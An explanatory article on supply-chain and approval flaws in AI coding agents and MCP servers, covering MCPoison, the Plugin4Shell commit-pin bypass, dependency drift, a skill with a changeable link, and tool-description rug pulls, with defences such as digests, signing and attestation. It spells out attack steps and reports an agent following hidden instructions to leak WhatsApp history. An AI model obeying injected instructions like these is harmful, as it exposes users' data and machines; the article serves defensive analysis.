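The code editor Cursor lets a project define its own MCP servers and reads their launch commands from the project's `.cursor` folder when a user opens it. Teams often keep this folder in a shared repository, so anyone who can change the repository can change the commands. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry when it first appeared, but until July 2025 it tied that approval only to the entry's name, so a changed command under the same name needed no new approval. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, describe how they used this to run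 commands on a victim's machine. Their employer, the security company Check Point, named the flaw MCPoison.

Suppose an attacker with write access to a shared project adds this entry:

```json
"accounts": { "command": "echo", "args": ["ready"] }
```

The command only prints a word, and the victim approves it. The attacker then changes the entry:

```json
"accounts": { "command": "cmd.exe", "args": ["/c", "shell.bat"] }
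```

The name was still `accounts`, so Cursor ran the new command without prompting for approval, both when the change arrived and whenever the victim reopened the project. In Check Point's demonstration, the script opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

The flaw has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. In an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), Cursor also mentions an attacker who edits the file on the victim's own machine. That attacker gains less, because someone who can edit the user's files can usually run code in other ways. Attacks through a shared repository are more serious, because write access to one text file gives the attacker lasting access to the machine of everyone who approved the entry.

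Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor didn't mention the problem in the release notes, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, brought back the prompt. According to the security company Tenable, attackers had not exploited the flaw before Cursor knew about it.

An agent program can tie approval to content by storing a digest beside the name:

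```
name only:         accounts
name and content:  accounts   sha256:<DIGEST-OF-ENTRY>
```

The second record protects only what the digest covers. If the entry runs `python accounts_server.py`, someone can rewrite `accounts_server.py` without changing the entry, so a prompt triggered by changes to the entry won't appear. An attacker could get approval for a harmless script and change it later, unless the digest also covers the script. Claude Code's approval prompt for plugins with a `command` source has the same limit.

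### A branch with the name of a commit

Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI (Google's terminal agent) let a catalogue pin a plugin to a commit, which identifies its content. But none of the four checked that it had received that commit. AIR, the company behind SkillJacking, published this flaw as Plugin4Shell on 17 September 2026. It had found the flaw in May, built working exploits for all four, and told the vendors in June.

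An installer can use a commit identifier in two ways. It can use it as a name, to request a certain state of the repository from Git, and as a digest, to check the result. The affected programs used it only as a name. In simplified form, three of them did this:

```
git clone <REPOSITORY> plugin
cd plugin
git checkout <COMMIT-A>
```

The last word of `git checkout` can be either a commit identifier or a branch name. Git allows almost any branch name, including one of 40 hexadecimal characters. If the word matches both a branch and a commit, Git chooses the branch, as AIR found. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository can exploit this in a few steps:

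1. The marketplace reviews commit A and writes its identifier into the catalogue.
2. The attacker creates a branch named after A's identifier and points it to commit B, which contains malicious files.
3. The attacker makes this the repository's default branch. When Git clones a repository, it normally creates a local branch only for the default one, and `git checkout` gives local branches priority.
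4. The agent program clones the repository and requests A. Git switches to the attacker's branch and puts B's files in the plugin's folder.
5. The agent program reports that it has installed the plugin at the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI had a different version of the problem. It fetched the pinned commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's label for whatever it fetched last. If the repository's default branch was also named `FETCH_HEAD`, Git checked out that branch instead of the pinned commit.

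In both versions, the attacker needs control of the plugin's repository but not of the catalogue. The attacker may be the plugin's author, or may have stolen the author's login or registered an abandoned account name. A marketplace could therefore review every plugin, pin the reviewed commit and still send its users to different code.

A comparison after checkout closes the gap:

```
git rev-parse HEAD
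```

`HEAD` is Git's label for the commit that is currently checked out. After the attack, this command prints B's identifier. The installer can compare that identifier with the pin, detect the mismatch, and stop before anything in the plugin runs. The attacker can't make the command print A's identifier by renaming branches, only by attacking SHA-1. The comparison also works against Gemini CLI's version of the flaw.

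A zip file's digest is harder to misuse in this way because an installer can use it only to check the download, not to find the file. A commit identifier also works as an address, so an installer that requests a commit and receives files can easily appear to have honoured the pin. This may be why four companies made the same mistake.

The comparison happens only at installation. The installed plugin is a folder of ordinary files, and any program with the user's permissions can edit them later. An agent program would have to recheck the files at every start to detect such edits.

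AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because it can also affect people who installed a plugin long ago. In Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, AIR explains that the same checkout runs again during automatic updates. An attacker can publish a harmless new commit, C, and wait for the marketplace to review it and move the pin from A to C. If the attacker then creates a branch named after C, users whose agents update automatically receive the malicious files.

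Third-party marketplaces in Claude Code don't update automatically by default, so their users were exposed only when they started an update themselves or installed a plugin for the first time. AIR's claim that automatic updates are the default in Claude Code and Codex is therefore too broad for Claude Code.

### How the vendors responded

Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the flaw, while Google decided not to. GitHub had no fix for Copilot when AIR published. On 27 September 2026, Digital Matters, a technology website, compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages.

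| Agent program | Response | What the vendor's pages showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Nine release notes, none about this fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix when AIR published | No changelog entry about checking the commit |
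| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, which Google confirmed to AIR on 4 August | Google had moved consumer users to its successor, Antigravity, in June |

Like Cursor a year earlier, Anthropic released a security fix without mentioning it in the release notes, so administrators who use those notes to decide which updates are urgent had no reason to hurry. Digital Matters cites a report in The Hacker News that by 18 September the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. A tool that searches for known vulnerabilities by CVE number would therefore have missed it too.

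Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, which, according to Help Net Security, doesn't have the plugin pinning system that the attack exploits. Users who switch avoid this flaw, but they don't get the guarantee that the pin was supposed to provide.

In its defence, GitHub explained that its platform prevents anyone from creating branches or tags that imitate commit identifiers, according to the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it. AIR agrees that GitHub rejects such branch names, but says that Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them and that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere.

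GitHub's rule blocks the branch-name trick for plugins hosted on GitHub, so AIR's "millions of agents" refers to how many agents lacked the check, not how many had a plugin that an attacker could replace. But the rule doesn't fix Copilot. GitHub's documentation describes a pinned plugin as immune to force-pushes (which overwrite a branch's history) and to moved branches, which wasn't true on other hosts. The plugin's author also chooses the host, so an attacker can choose one without the rule.

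AIR is right that the fix belongs in the agent program, where a check takes one line and works with every host. According to AIR, a marketplace rule that accepts only plugins hosted on GitHub would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and wouldn't stop the attack on Gemini CLI.

AIR, which has a commercial interest in the matter, also says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that no marketplace can fully close the gap, unless the filter does its own check or the marketplace accepts only safe hosts.

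*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recommends turning off automatic updates if an agent program doesn't fully verify its plugins. This prevents an attacker from silently replacing an installed plugin, but it doesn't protect someone installing the plugin for the first time.

### Was Plugin4Shell the first of its kind?

AIR calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". It argues that earlier research targeted the model or the agent, whereas this flaw affects the marketplaces that distribute add-ons.

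That claim is too broad. Thirteen months earlier, Check Point's *CVE-2025-54136* had described MCPoison as part of a broader AI supply chain risk. In that case, too, a component changed after approval and reached its victims through a shared repository. OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, also includes a category for supply chain attacks and dependency tampering, *MCP04:2025*, in its list of MCP risks.

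*MCP Server Supply Chain Risk* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an earlier marketplace flaw, in the registry Smithery.ai, that exposed login tokens giving control over more than 3,000 hosted MCP servers. It was a path traversal flaw, which lets an outsider reach files outside the folder a service is meant to share. The flaw was in the distribution layer, and the article appeared five months before AIR's.

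AIR's distinction also conflicts with its own analysis. It says a marketplace can't fully fix Plugin4Shell because the agent program resolves the pin, so the flaw is in the agent program. AIR could more plausibly make the narrower claim that Plugin4Shell was the first published way around commit pins in several major agent programs at once. That would still be important, since marketplaces relied on these pins to stop plugins from changing after review.

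### One release with fifteen sets of dependencies

Even a correctly verified commit covers only the files in its repository. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports a study by James Lagermann of Corelight, which sells network monitoring. In Corelight's lab, AI assistants on an administrator's workstation used uvx to start several MCP servers, each pinned in the settings to an exact release tag, PyPI version or Git commit.

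Over five weeks, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although its version number and configuration stayed the same. Twenty-three of its 69 packages changed version, including the cryptography library, the library for JSON Web Tokens (a common format for login tokens) and the MCP development kit.

A malicious version of any of these packages would have had valuable access. In one week, the servers on this workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

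The server's project had a lock file with digests, but uvx didn't use it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment (the folder with its installed packages), it chose versions from PyPI again based on the package's declared dependencies. These often allow a range of versions, and uvx can install any new release within that range.

A narrow version range offers little protection against an attacker who has the publisher's credentials. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* warns that attackers on npm used patch releases, the smallest kind of update, which even the range `~1.2.3` would have accepted because it allows any 1.2 release from 1.2.3 on. Stacklok, which sells tools for running MCP servers, advises maintainers to keep a lock file in their repository. Corelight's case shows that a lock file isn't enough if users start the server with a launcher that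 ignores it.

The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and most starts reused a cached environment. But the cache contained 19 builds of the same release and commit, or about one every two days. These builds probably belong to the server with 15 dependency sets. If so, four of the rebuilds repeated an earlier set.

The rebuild rate matters because a hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours. Nineteen builds in five weeks is one every 44 hours. Suppose an attacker's version of a dependency stays on PyPI for six hours and falls within the accepted range. If rebuilds are evenly spaced and the attack comes at a random time, the chance that a given machine installs it is about 6/44, or 14%. For a company with ten such machines that rebuild independently, the chance that at least one installs it is

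1 − (1 − 6/44)^10 ≈ 77%.

This illustration, which is not a Corelight result, shows why a short attack can still reach a company that never changed its settings.

Constant change also makes attacks harder to notice. OWASP lists changed package hashes and silently installed new dependencies as signs of an attack. On Corelight's workstation, ordinary rebuilds produced changes like these every few days, so most alerts for them would have been false alarms.

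Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them (66%), the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installed the server or built its container image. A server that fetches packages at every launch can pick up a malicious version any time it starts, while one that fetches them at installation or build is exposed only then. The 35 servers were not a random sample, so 66% isn't an estimate for all MCP servers.

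Lagermann told Zorz that every administrator he had talked to used at least one server with this weakness, though this evidence is anecdotal. He notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that share them. One company that hosts an exchange for agents has since added the issue to its security reviews, and one vendor is repackaging its server.

### What happened when Corelight froze the servers

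Corelight then pinned each of five servers to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with digests, turned off update checks and launched the installed program directly, without uvx. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started these servers 457 times, and the list of installed packages always matched the one from installation day.

The number of starts adds little evidence, because nothing in this arrangement should fetch a package at launch. The test does show that no forgotten updater was running in the background. It lasted two weeks, compared with five for the observation, but at one rebuild every 44 hours, a server started through uvx would have been rebuilt seven or eight times in those two weeks. The test compared lists of packages, so it might have missed a change to an installed package's files.

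When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have installed that day, and some of those packages were important for security. The lock file had kept the maintainers' earlier choices, including any vulnerabilities that later releases had fixed, so someone has to decide when to update the pin.

### A harmless skill with a changeable link

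A component with no package dependencies can still bring in new content after the check. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with `brand-landingpage`, a skill that interviewed users about their brand and then designed a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the skill's text and the traces it left on GitHub.

The skill's file contained no malicious code. Its preparation steps told the agent to consult the documentation for Stitch's development kit, treat it as "the ground truth", install the kit if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that a conscientious author could write the same instructions for a new and changing product. But the documentation link at the end of the file led to a lookalike address that AIR controlled instead of Google's own site.

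AIR could therefore change what the agent read without changing the skill. A scan of SKILL.md would find ordinary setup instructions, and a scan of the linked page would cover only its contents at that moment. AIR could later replace the page with instructions to install something else, and SKILL.md already directed the agent to follow the page's instructions.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. This result comes from AIR itself, but it is plausible because the malicious part was not in the file the scanners examined.

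A commit pin would have worked as designed but protected nobody, because AIR changed the page and left SKILL.md alone. The file's digest would have matched before and after the change. The Paperclip clones also relied on content outside the repository, but their setup document contained an explicit instruction for the agent to download and run a program, which might have made a reviewer suspicious. To catch the problem in AIR's skill, a reviewer had to notice that the address was wrong.

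AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Neither Constantin nor Hoppe presents this number as independently verified. Hoppe confirmed that the skill was in a public GitHub collection, that it was added through a pull request (a proposed change that the collection's maintainers can review), and what its instructions were. These facts show that the method could get past a review, but not how many agents followed the link.

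The unit being counted is also uncertain, because one person can run several agents. AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement, so even an accurate total wouldn't show how far such a skill would spread without one. Help Net Security writes that the skill spread "before being pulled", but Hoppe found the file still available on GitHub on 23 September, three months after AIR's report, so it had evidently not been removed everywhere.

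Skill authors can avoid this problem by putting the documentation in the skill's folder, where the commit covers it. If a skill has to download a file, it can include the file's digest and check the file against it before use. Neither method works when the agent needs the latest version of a page, as it often does with documentation for a new product. For such pages, an administrator can restrict which addresses the agent may contact, but the owner of a permitted address can still change its content.

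This is the hardest of the four conditions to meet, because agents are meant to read web pages and call outside services. A remote MCP server can't meet it at all, since its operator supplies something new with every response.

### A perfect pin on harmful code

Even if all four conditions hold, the pin guarantees only that the user gets the chosen bytes, not that those bytes are safe. SHA-256 hashes a password stealer the same way it hashes a calculator, and a lock file will reproduce either one exactly. Someone has to review the code before pinning it to judge whether it is acceptable, and that reviewer can be wrong.

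A pin does make that review more useful, because two people who record the same digest know they have examined the same file. Without a fixed version, a reviewer's approval may apply to code that nobody is running any more.

The security company Bishop Fox draws a similar lesson from postmark-mcp, the email package whose author added one malicious line after fifteen harmless versions. It recommends reviewing community packages before adopting them, pinning them internally and reviewing them again before moving the pin. Someone who first installed version 1.0.16 without reviewing it could have approved its exact content, verified the download, locked every dependency and blocked all later downloads. The digest would have matched at every start, and the package's author would still have received a copy of every email.

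## Can an MCP server be pinned when it runs on someone else's machine?

The user of a remote MCP server has no copy of its code to pin, but can pin its tool definitions, because the server has to send them before the model can use its tools. This catches an important kind of change after approval, a change to the definitions, but misses changes elsewhere on the server.

Even a remote server's address can move to a different host while its name stays the same. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined a copy of the official MCP Registry from August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 (4.2%) had made such a move. Kraishan didn't contact the servers, and many of these moves may be ordinary changes of hosting company.

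The registry can't supply a reference copy of the definitions either, because its entries have no field for them. Each entry has a description, but *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) explains that this is a blurb of at most 100 characters, separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. Users or their agent programs therefore have to keep their own record of the definitions they approved.

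### How an agent program learns of a change

Under the specification of July 2026, a changed definition reaches the agent program as follows:

1. The agent program sends `tools/list`, and the server returns its definitions, in several pages if the list is long. The reply includes a lifetime during which the agent program can reuse the list. In the specification's example this is five minutes.
2. If the agent program wants to hear about changes, it opens a stream with `subscriptions/listen` and asks for notices about the tool list.
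3. When the list changes, the server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed`. The notice doesn't include the new definitions.
4. The agent program sends `tools/list` again and receives them.

The notice is only recommended, even for servers that have declared support for it. An attacker can leave it out, and the agent program then receives the altered definition the next time it requests the list. Some programs also ignore the notice, as users of the Cursor editor complained in *MCP*, a thread on its forum. A defence therefore has to check every list that arrives, with or without a notice.

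The specification doesn't require such a check. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has no rule that a tool definition must carry a version, digest or signature, or that a changed definition needs new approval. It does tell agent programs to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional hints about its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends showing users which tools the model can see and asking for confirmation before sensitive operations.

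### Invariant Labs' fact of the day

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, warned about changed definitions and called them MCP rug pulls. Six days later, the company's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated one. The researchers connected an agent in Cursor to a trusted server for WhatsApp messages and to their own server, which offered a single tool named `get_fact_of_the_day`.

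On the first launch, the tool had a harmless description: "Get a random fact of the day." From the second launch on, the description contained instructions for the model to redirect every WhatsApp message to a certain phone number and include the user's earlier messages. The agent did so and leaked the chat history in its context. Cursor asked for confirmation before sending, but the dialog showed only an unfamiliar number and the word "Hi", with the rest of the message out of sight to the right.

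The model never called the fact tool. An agent program that compares definitions only when the model calls a tool would have missed this attack, because the new description did its harm as soon as it entered the context. Pinning the server's package wouldn't have helped either, since the researchers had built the switch into the server's code and the same bytes produced both descriptions. A definition check is therefore useful for local servers too.

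As of April 2026, the security vendor PolicyLayer had found no publicly named victim of such a change in production. The postmark-mcp case was a different attack, in which the developer altered the package's code. The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because a victim whose agent program doesn't keep old definitions has nothing to compare with the new ones.

### Pinning a definition

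Invariant Labs recommended checking descriptions against a stored hash. As an algorithm, the defence looks like this:

1. Fetch the complete tool list, including all its pages.
2. Write each definition in a canonical form, a standard layout in which the fields are in alphabetical order and there are no spaces or line breaks between them.
3. Compute the SHA-256 digest of each canonical definition.
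4. At approval, show the user the full definition. Store its digest and text under the server's address and the tool's name.
5. On every later listing, repeat steps 1 to 3 and compare the digests before the model sees anything.
6. Pass on the definitions that match. Withhold any new or changed ones until someone has reviewed the difference, and then store the new digest or keep the tool blocked.

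The canonical form is necessary because two JSON texts can have the same meaning and different bytes. Suppose the accounts server from the invoice example sends the fields of one tool in a new order (the input schema is left out here):

```
at approval:     {"name": "add_totals", "description": "Adds a row of totals."}
today:           {"description": "Adds a row of totals.", "name": "add_totals"}
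canonical form:  {"description":"Adds a row of totals.","name":"add_totals"}
```

Both versions have the same canonical form and therefore the same digest. Suppose the operator has also reworded a second tool and added a third:

| Tool | Change since approval | Digest | What the agent program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add_totals` | Fields in a different order | Same | Passes the definition to the model |
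| `read_table` | "Reads rows from a table" is now "Returns rows from a table" | Different | Withholds it and shows the reviewer the changed word |
| `export_table` | New tool | None stored | Withholds it and shows the reviewer the whole definition |

The new tool needs as much care as the reworded one, because its description can steer how the model uses the other two. The agent program can keep the digest of a tool that disappears and compare it with the tool's new digest if the tool returns.

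The digest has to cover the whole definition. Each parameter in the input schema can have its own description, which can also hide instructions. A server can also add the field `x-mcp-header` to a parameter without changing any sentence in the description. Some agent programs then copy the parameter's value into a header of the web request, where network equipment along the way may read it. The canonical form also has to keep text inside quotation marks unchanged. Invariant Labs' malicious description used a long row of spaces to push the stolen messages out of view, and a program that ignored repeated spaces before hashing would miss a change only to those spaces.

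Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presented a scanner that keeps such hashes. It runs only when the user starts it, so it doesn't detect a change until the next scan. A malicious server could also recognise the scanner, because the current specification says programs should identify themselves with every request. The server could then send the scanner the harmless list and Cursor the harmful one. It is safer for the agent program to make the comparison itself, on the same list that the model will read. In March 2026, agent programs didn't alert users to changed definitions, according to the MCP threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026).

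### False alarms from ordinary updates

Most changed definitions are probably harmless. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked servers on npm and the hosting service Smithery, and found that 32.5% of their initial tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been removed. At that rate, a user who approved 40 tools would eventually have to review about 13 changed ones, plus any new tools. If none of the 13 is an attack, the user may well start approving changes without reading them.

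Some servers also change their tool lists during normal use. The Cursor forum thread describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user has logged in, and others that add tools to suit the kind of project they find. Under the July 2026 specification, a server's list may still depend on the user's login credentials, but it must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request. An agent program can therefore store a separate set of digests for each login. If the server follows the specification, any difference from those digests means that the operator has changed something.

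*MCPShield* (2026) tries to reduce the number of reviews by having a language model score changes from 1 to 5. Its instructions say that a change is not malicious in itself, and that high scores are for behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. This could separate reworded help text from new requests for secret files. But the scoring model may have to read text the attacker wrote, which can include instructions aimed at that model too. Using the score to decide which changes a person reviews first is therefore safer than using it to approve them.

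### What an unchanged definition leaves open

An unchanged definition is no evidence that the code behind it is unchanged, or that the data the code returns is safe. The operator of the accounts server could start copying every table to a competitor without changing the description of `read_table`.

The returned data can be harmful even if the operator is honest. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used only the trusted WhatsApp server and sent the victim a message with hidden instructions. When the agent listed the chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. Every tool definition would still have matched its stored digest. The researchers found this attack harder than using a malicious tool description, because they had to adapt the text to its surroundings, so pinning definitions still blocks the easier attack.

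A defender can detect changed behaviour by testing the tool itself. The method in *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is to record a trusted tool's answers to a bank of test inputs, then later repeat a secret random selection of those inputs and compare the answers. The comparison leaves out values that normally vary, such as timestamps. In an eleven-week check of 59 tools from 16 published servers, seven tools began to give different answers although their version pins hadn't changed, but these results don't show malice. Three of the changes followed a reinstallation at the same version, which fits the shifting dependencies that Corelight observed.

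If a change affects a share p of the possible test inputs, the chance that m random tests all miss it is about (1 − p)^m. With p = 5% and m = 64, that chance is about 4%. If no recorded input triggers the change, p is zero and more tests don't help. Chen and colleagues found that an exact comparison with 64 tests rejected all replacements of the eight tools whose changes the inputs could reveal, but that replacements of two other tools always passed, even though they corrupted the agent's real work.

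Such tests can't detect a theft that leaves the answers unchanged, so the harmful version of postmark-mcp would have passed. Some tools are also poorly suited to testing. A test of `add_totals` writes to the accounts, and the answer from `read_table` changes whenever someone updates the table.

### Signed definitions

*ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign their tool definitions and give every version a permanent identifier. Gaire and colleagues describe a form of this scheme in which a registry stores the public keys, the signed definitions and a log of changes. If one of Kraishan's 370 servers appeared at a new host, a signature with the old key would be evidence that the original provider had approved the definitions there. An outsider who had taken over the address but didn't have the key couldn't produce that signature.

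Invariant Labs, however, could have signed both descriptions of its fact tool. An agent program that accepts any change signed with a known key would avoid false alarms, but it would also accept a malicious change from the provider. The program still has to compare a signed definition with what the user approved.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding a digest of the tool's dependencies to the signed record and entering it in a public log. A user could compare that digest with the packages installed on a local server. For a remote server, the digest is only the operator's claim, because nobody else can inspect the machine. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed MCP extension, also relies on signatures rather than a check of the running machine, despite its title.

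### AttestMCP and the fall from 52.8% to 12.4%

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, propose a broader extension called AttestMCP. It has four main parts:

- A certificate lists the server's general capabilities, such as "tools" or "resources". The makers of agent programs would run the authorities that issue it.
- An authentication code, a timestamp and a random number protect each message against alteration and replay.
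- A label marks sampling requests, in which a server asks the user's model to generate text, so that the model's program can tell them from the user's own requests.
- Data from one server may go to another only with the user's permission.

None of these parts pins the server. The certificate contains no digest of the server's code or tool definitions, so the fact-of-the-day server could have changed its description and kept a valid certificate.

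Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP in 847 attack scenarios with five servers and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They report these rates of successful attacks:

| Attack | Plain MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack through one server on another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
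| Sampling requests | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The overall figure of 8.7% is the same as the paper's result for strict isolation, where no data passes between servers and agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% without isolation. AttestMCP asks the user by default, and in that setting 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. The overall figure therefore seems to include a stricter and less useful setting than the recommended default.

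The overall row is also inconsistent with the others. If it is an average over the four types of attack, any weighting that gives 52.8% for plain MCP gives at least 13.8% with AttestMCP, which is higher than the reported 12.4%. The difference is small, but the paper doesn't explain it.

Maloyan and Namiot attribute the two largest reductions to isolation and the labels on sampling requests. They didn't test the parts separately, so the share that certificates contributed is unknown. The Model Context Protocol project has since deprecated sampling and advises against adding it to new programs (*Key Changes*, 2026), so that part of the benefit will matter less. Maloyan and Namiot also acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't stop a properly certified server from sending malicious content, and that their results assume users read each permission request carefully. The fall to 12.4% is some evidence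 for separating servers from one another, but it doesn't show that a client can verify what a remote server runs.

### Hardware attestation of the running server

Hardware attestation comes closest to a digest of remote code. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates even from the operating system. *TrustMee* (2026) works with three such technologies, AMD SNP, Intel TDX and Intel SGX. Applied to an MCP server, the check would go as follows:

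1. The agent program sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The processor returns a signed report with the nonce and a measurement, which is a hash of the code and configuration that it loaded at the start.
3. The agent program checks that the signature leads back to the processor's manufacturer, that the nonce is its own, and that the measurement matches the approved one.

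*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that if all three checks succeed, the user has evidence that the approved software started in a genuine protected environment. The paper is about verifying the use of a secret AI model, but a company that won't publish its server's code could use the same idea. An outside reviewer would inspect the code in private and publish the approved measurement. If the operator later added a line like the one in postmark-mcp, the new build would have a different measurement and the agent program could refuse to connect.

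The report also has to be tied to the encrypted connection, for example by including the connection's public key. Otherwise an operator could run the approved server to answer the attestation request and have a different program handle the user's data. The user must also trust the manufacturer and the hardware's isolation.

A measurement taken when the server starts doesn't cover what it loads later. If approved code fetches its rules from a database, the operator can change the rules without changing the measurement, just as AIR changed the page that its pinned skill linked to. Every legitimate update also changes the measurement, so someone has to review new versions here as well.

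Neither *TrustMee* nor the paper on grant evaluation deals with MCP, and the protocol's rules for tools don't include an exchange of attestation reports. An operator and an agent program would have to agree on how to exchange them. If the publisher also offers the server as a container image, running that image locally and pinning it by digest is simpler.

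## What do signatures and provenance records prove?

When the accounts server from the invoice example gets a new release, the user has no approved digest for it yet and has to judge whether it comes from the people who made the last one. Signatures and provenance records provide evidence of this, but they prove different things in different systems, and users often think they prove more than they do.

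### A publisher's signature

A valid signature made with an ordinary long-lived key proves that someone who had the private key approved the exact bytes that were signed. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature covers hidden malicious code in a file just as it covers the rest.

An unsigned author name proves less than a signed one, because Git lets anyone enter any name and email address as a commit's author. In a May 2026 attack analysed by Unit 42, a malicious commit carried the name and email address of Anthropic's Claude.

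Long-lived keys are also hard to manage. Sigstore's documentation says that publishers have to keep a private key safe for years, and that revocation (telling everyone to stop trusting a key) doesn't scale well. Someone who steals a key can sign malware in the publisher's name until users learn that it has been revoked.

### Sigstore's certificates and log

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore describes the process as follows:

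1. The publisher's software creates a new key pair. The publisher logs in with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues an OIDC token, a signed proof of who logged in. An automated build can get a token too, and that token identifies the workflow (the script that runs the build).
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that links the identity to the public key.
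3. The software signs the file and throws the private key away.
4. It enters the file's digest, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts additions but no changes.

The certificate has expired by the time most people install the file, so the user's software checks that the log entry was made while the certificate was valid. It also checks that the signature matches the file and that the certificate names the expected identity.

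According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a verified signature shows that someone who logged in to a given account through a given identity provider at a given time signed these exact bytes, assuming that nobody has compromised Sigstore or the provider. It doesn't show that this person was entitled to use the account, that they should have signed the file, or that the file is any good. An attacker who takes over the account gets a valid certificate and can sign anything that users trust the account to sign.

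The account's owner can detect such a theft by searching the log for signatures they didn't make. This only works if someone does the search, and some users may have installed the file by then.

Users also need a rule about whose signatures to accept. A program that accepts any valid Sigstore signature stops almost no attackers, because they can sign with their own accounts.

### The Update Framework and old releases

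A signature stays valid after the software becomes dangerous to use. Suppose version 1.4.0 of the accounts server has a serious flaw and 1.4.1 fixes it. An attacker who controls a download mirror can keep offering 1.4.0 with its genuine signature. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a rollback attack if the client has already seen newer files, and a freeze attack if the client keeps receiving the same files and is not shown newer ones.

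The Update Framework, or TUF, counters both with signed metadata about the whole repository. The Update Framework divides the work among four roles with separate keys:

| Role | What its keys sign | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for the other roles | Continued use of a revoked key |
| Targets | The names, sizes and digests of the files | Replacement of a file |
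| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets metadata | Combinations of metadata that never existed together |
| Timestamp | The digest of the latest snapshot, signed again at regular intervals | Unnoticed replay of old metadata |

The client stores the number of the newest version it has seen and rejects anything older. If the timestamp expires and no new one arrives, the client can detect that something is wrong, so an attacker can still block an update but can't make it look as though none exists. A successful check proves that the holders of the repository's keys list a file with this name, size and digest in a catalogue that was current when they last signed the timestamp.

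TUF also expects thieves to get some of the keys. A role can require signatures from several, and Sigstore, which uses TUF to distribute its own public keys, gives the example of three signatures out of five root keys. If each key has a probability p of being stolen, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least three is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

For p = 1%, this is about 0.001%, a thousandth of the risk with a single key. Independence is the weak assumption, because a burglar could steal all five keys at once if they were kept in the same office. Sigstore's key holders belong to different organisations and live in different places.

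TUF can't stop someone who controls enough targets keys from listing malware. Rollback protection is also weaker for new users, because their clients have no earlier version to compare against and must rely on expiry dates.

### in-toto attestations

Attestations need a common format so that programs from different makers can read them. in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a supply chain, provides one. in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, in version 1.0, links a subject (one or more files, identified by digest) to a predicate, the claim about them. For the accounts server, a shortened statement might be:

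```json
{
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "accounts-server-1.4.0.tgz",
      "digest": { "sha256": "<DIGEST>" }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "<BUILD-PROVENANCE>",
  "predicate": {
    "builder": "<BUILD-SERVICE>",
    "source": "example-firm/accounts-server",
    "commit": "<COMMIT>"
  }
}
```

A signed attestation proves that the signer made a particular claim about the bytes with a particular digest. The claim may concern a build, a code review or a malware scan, and it can be wrong. Even a true claim may not show that a skill is safe. A scanner could truthfully have attested that it found nothing in AIR's `brand-landingpage` skill, because the harmful part was on a web page.

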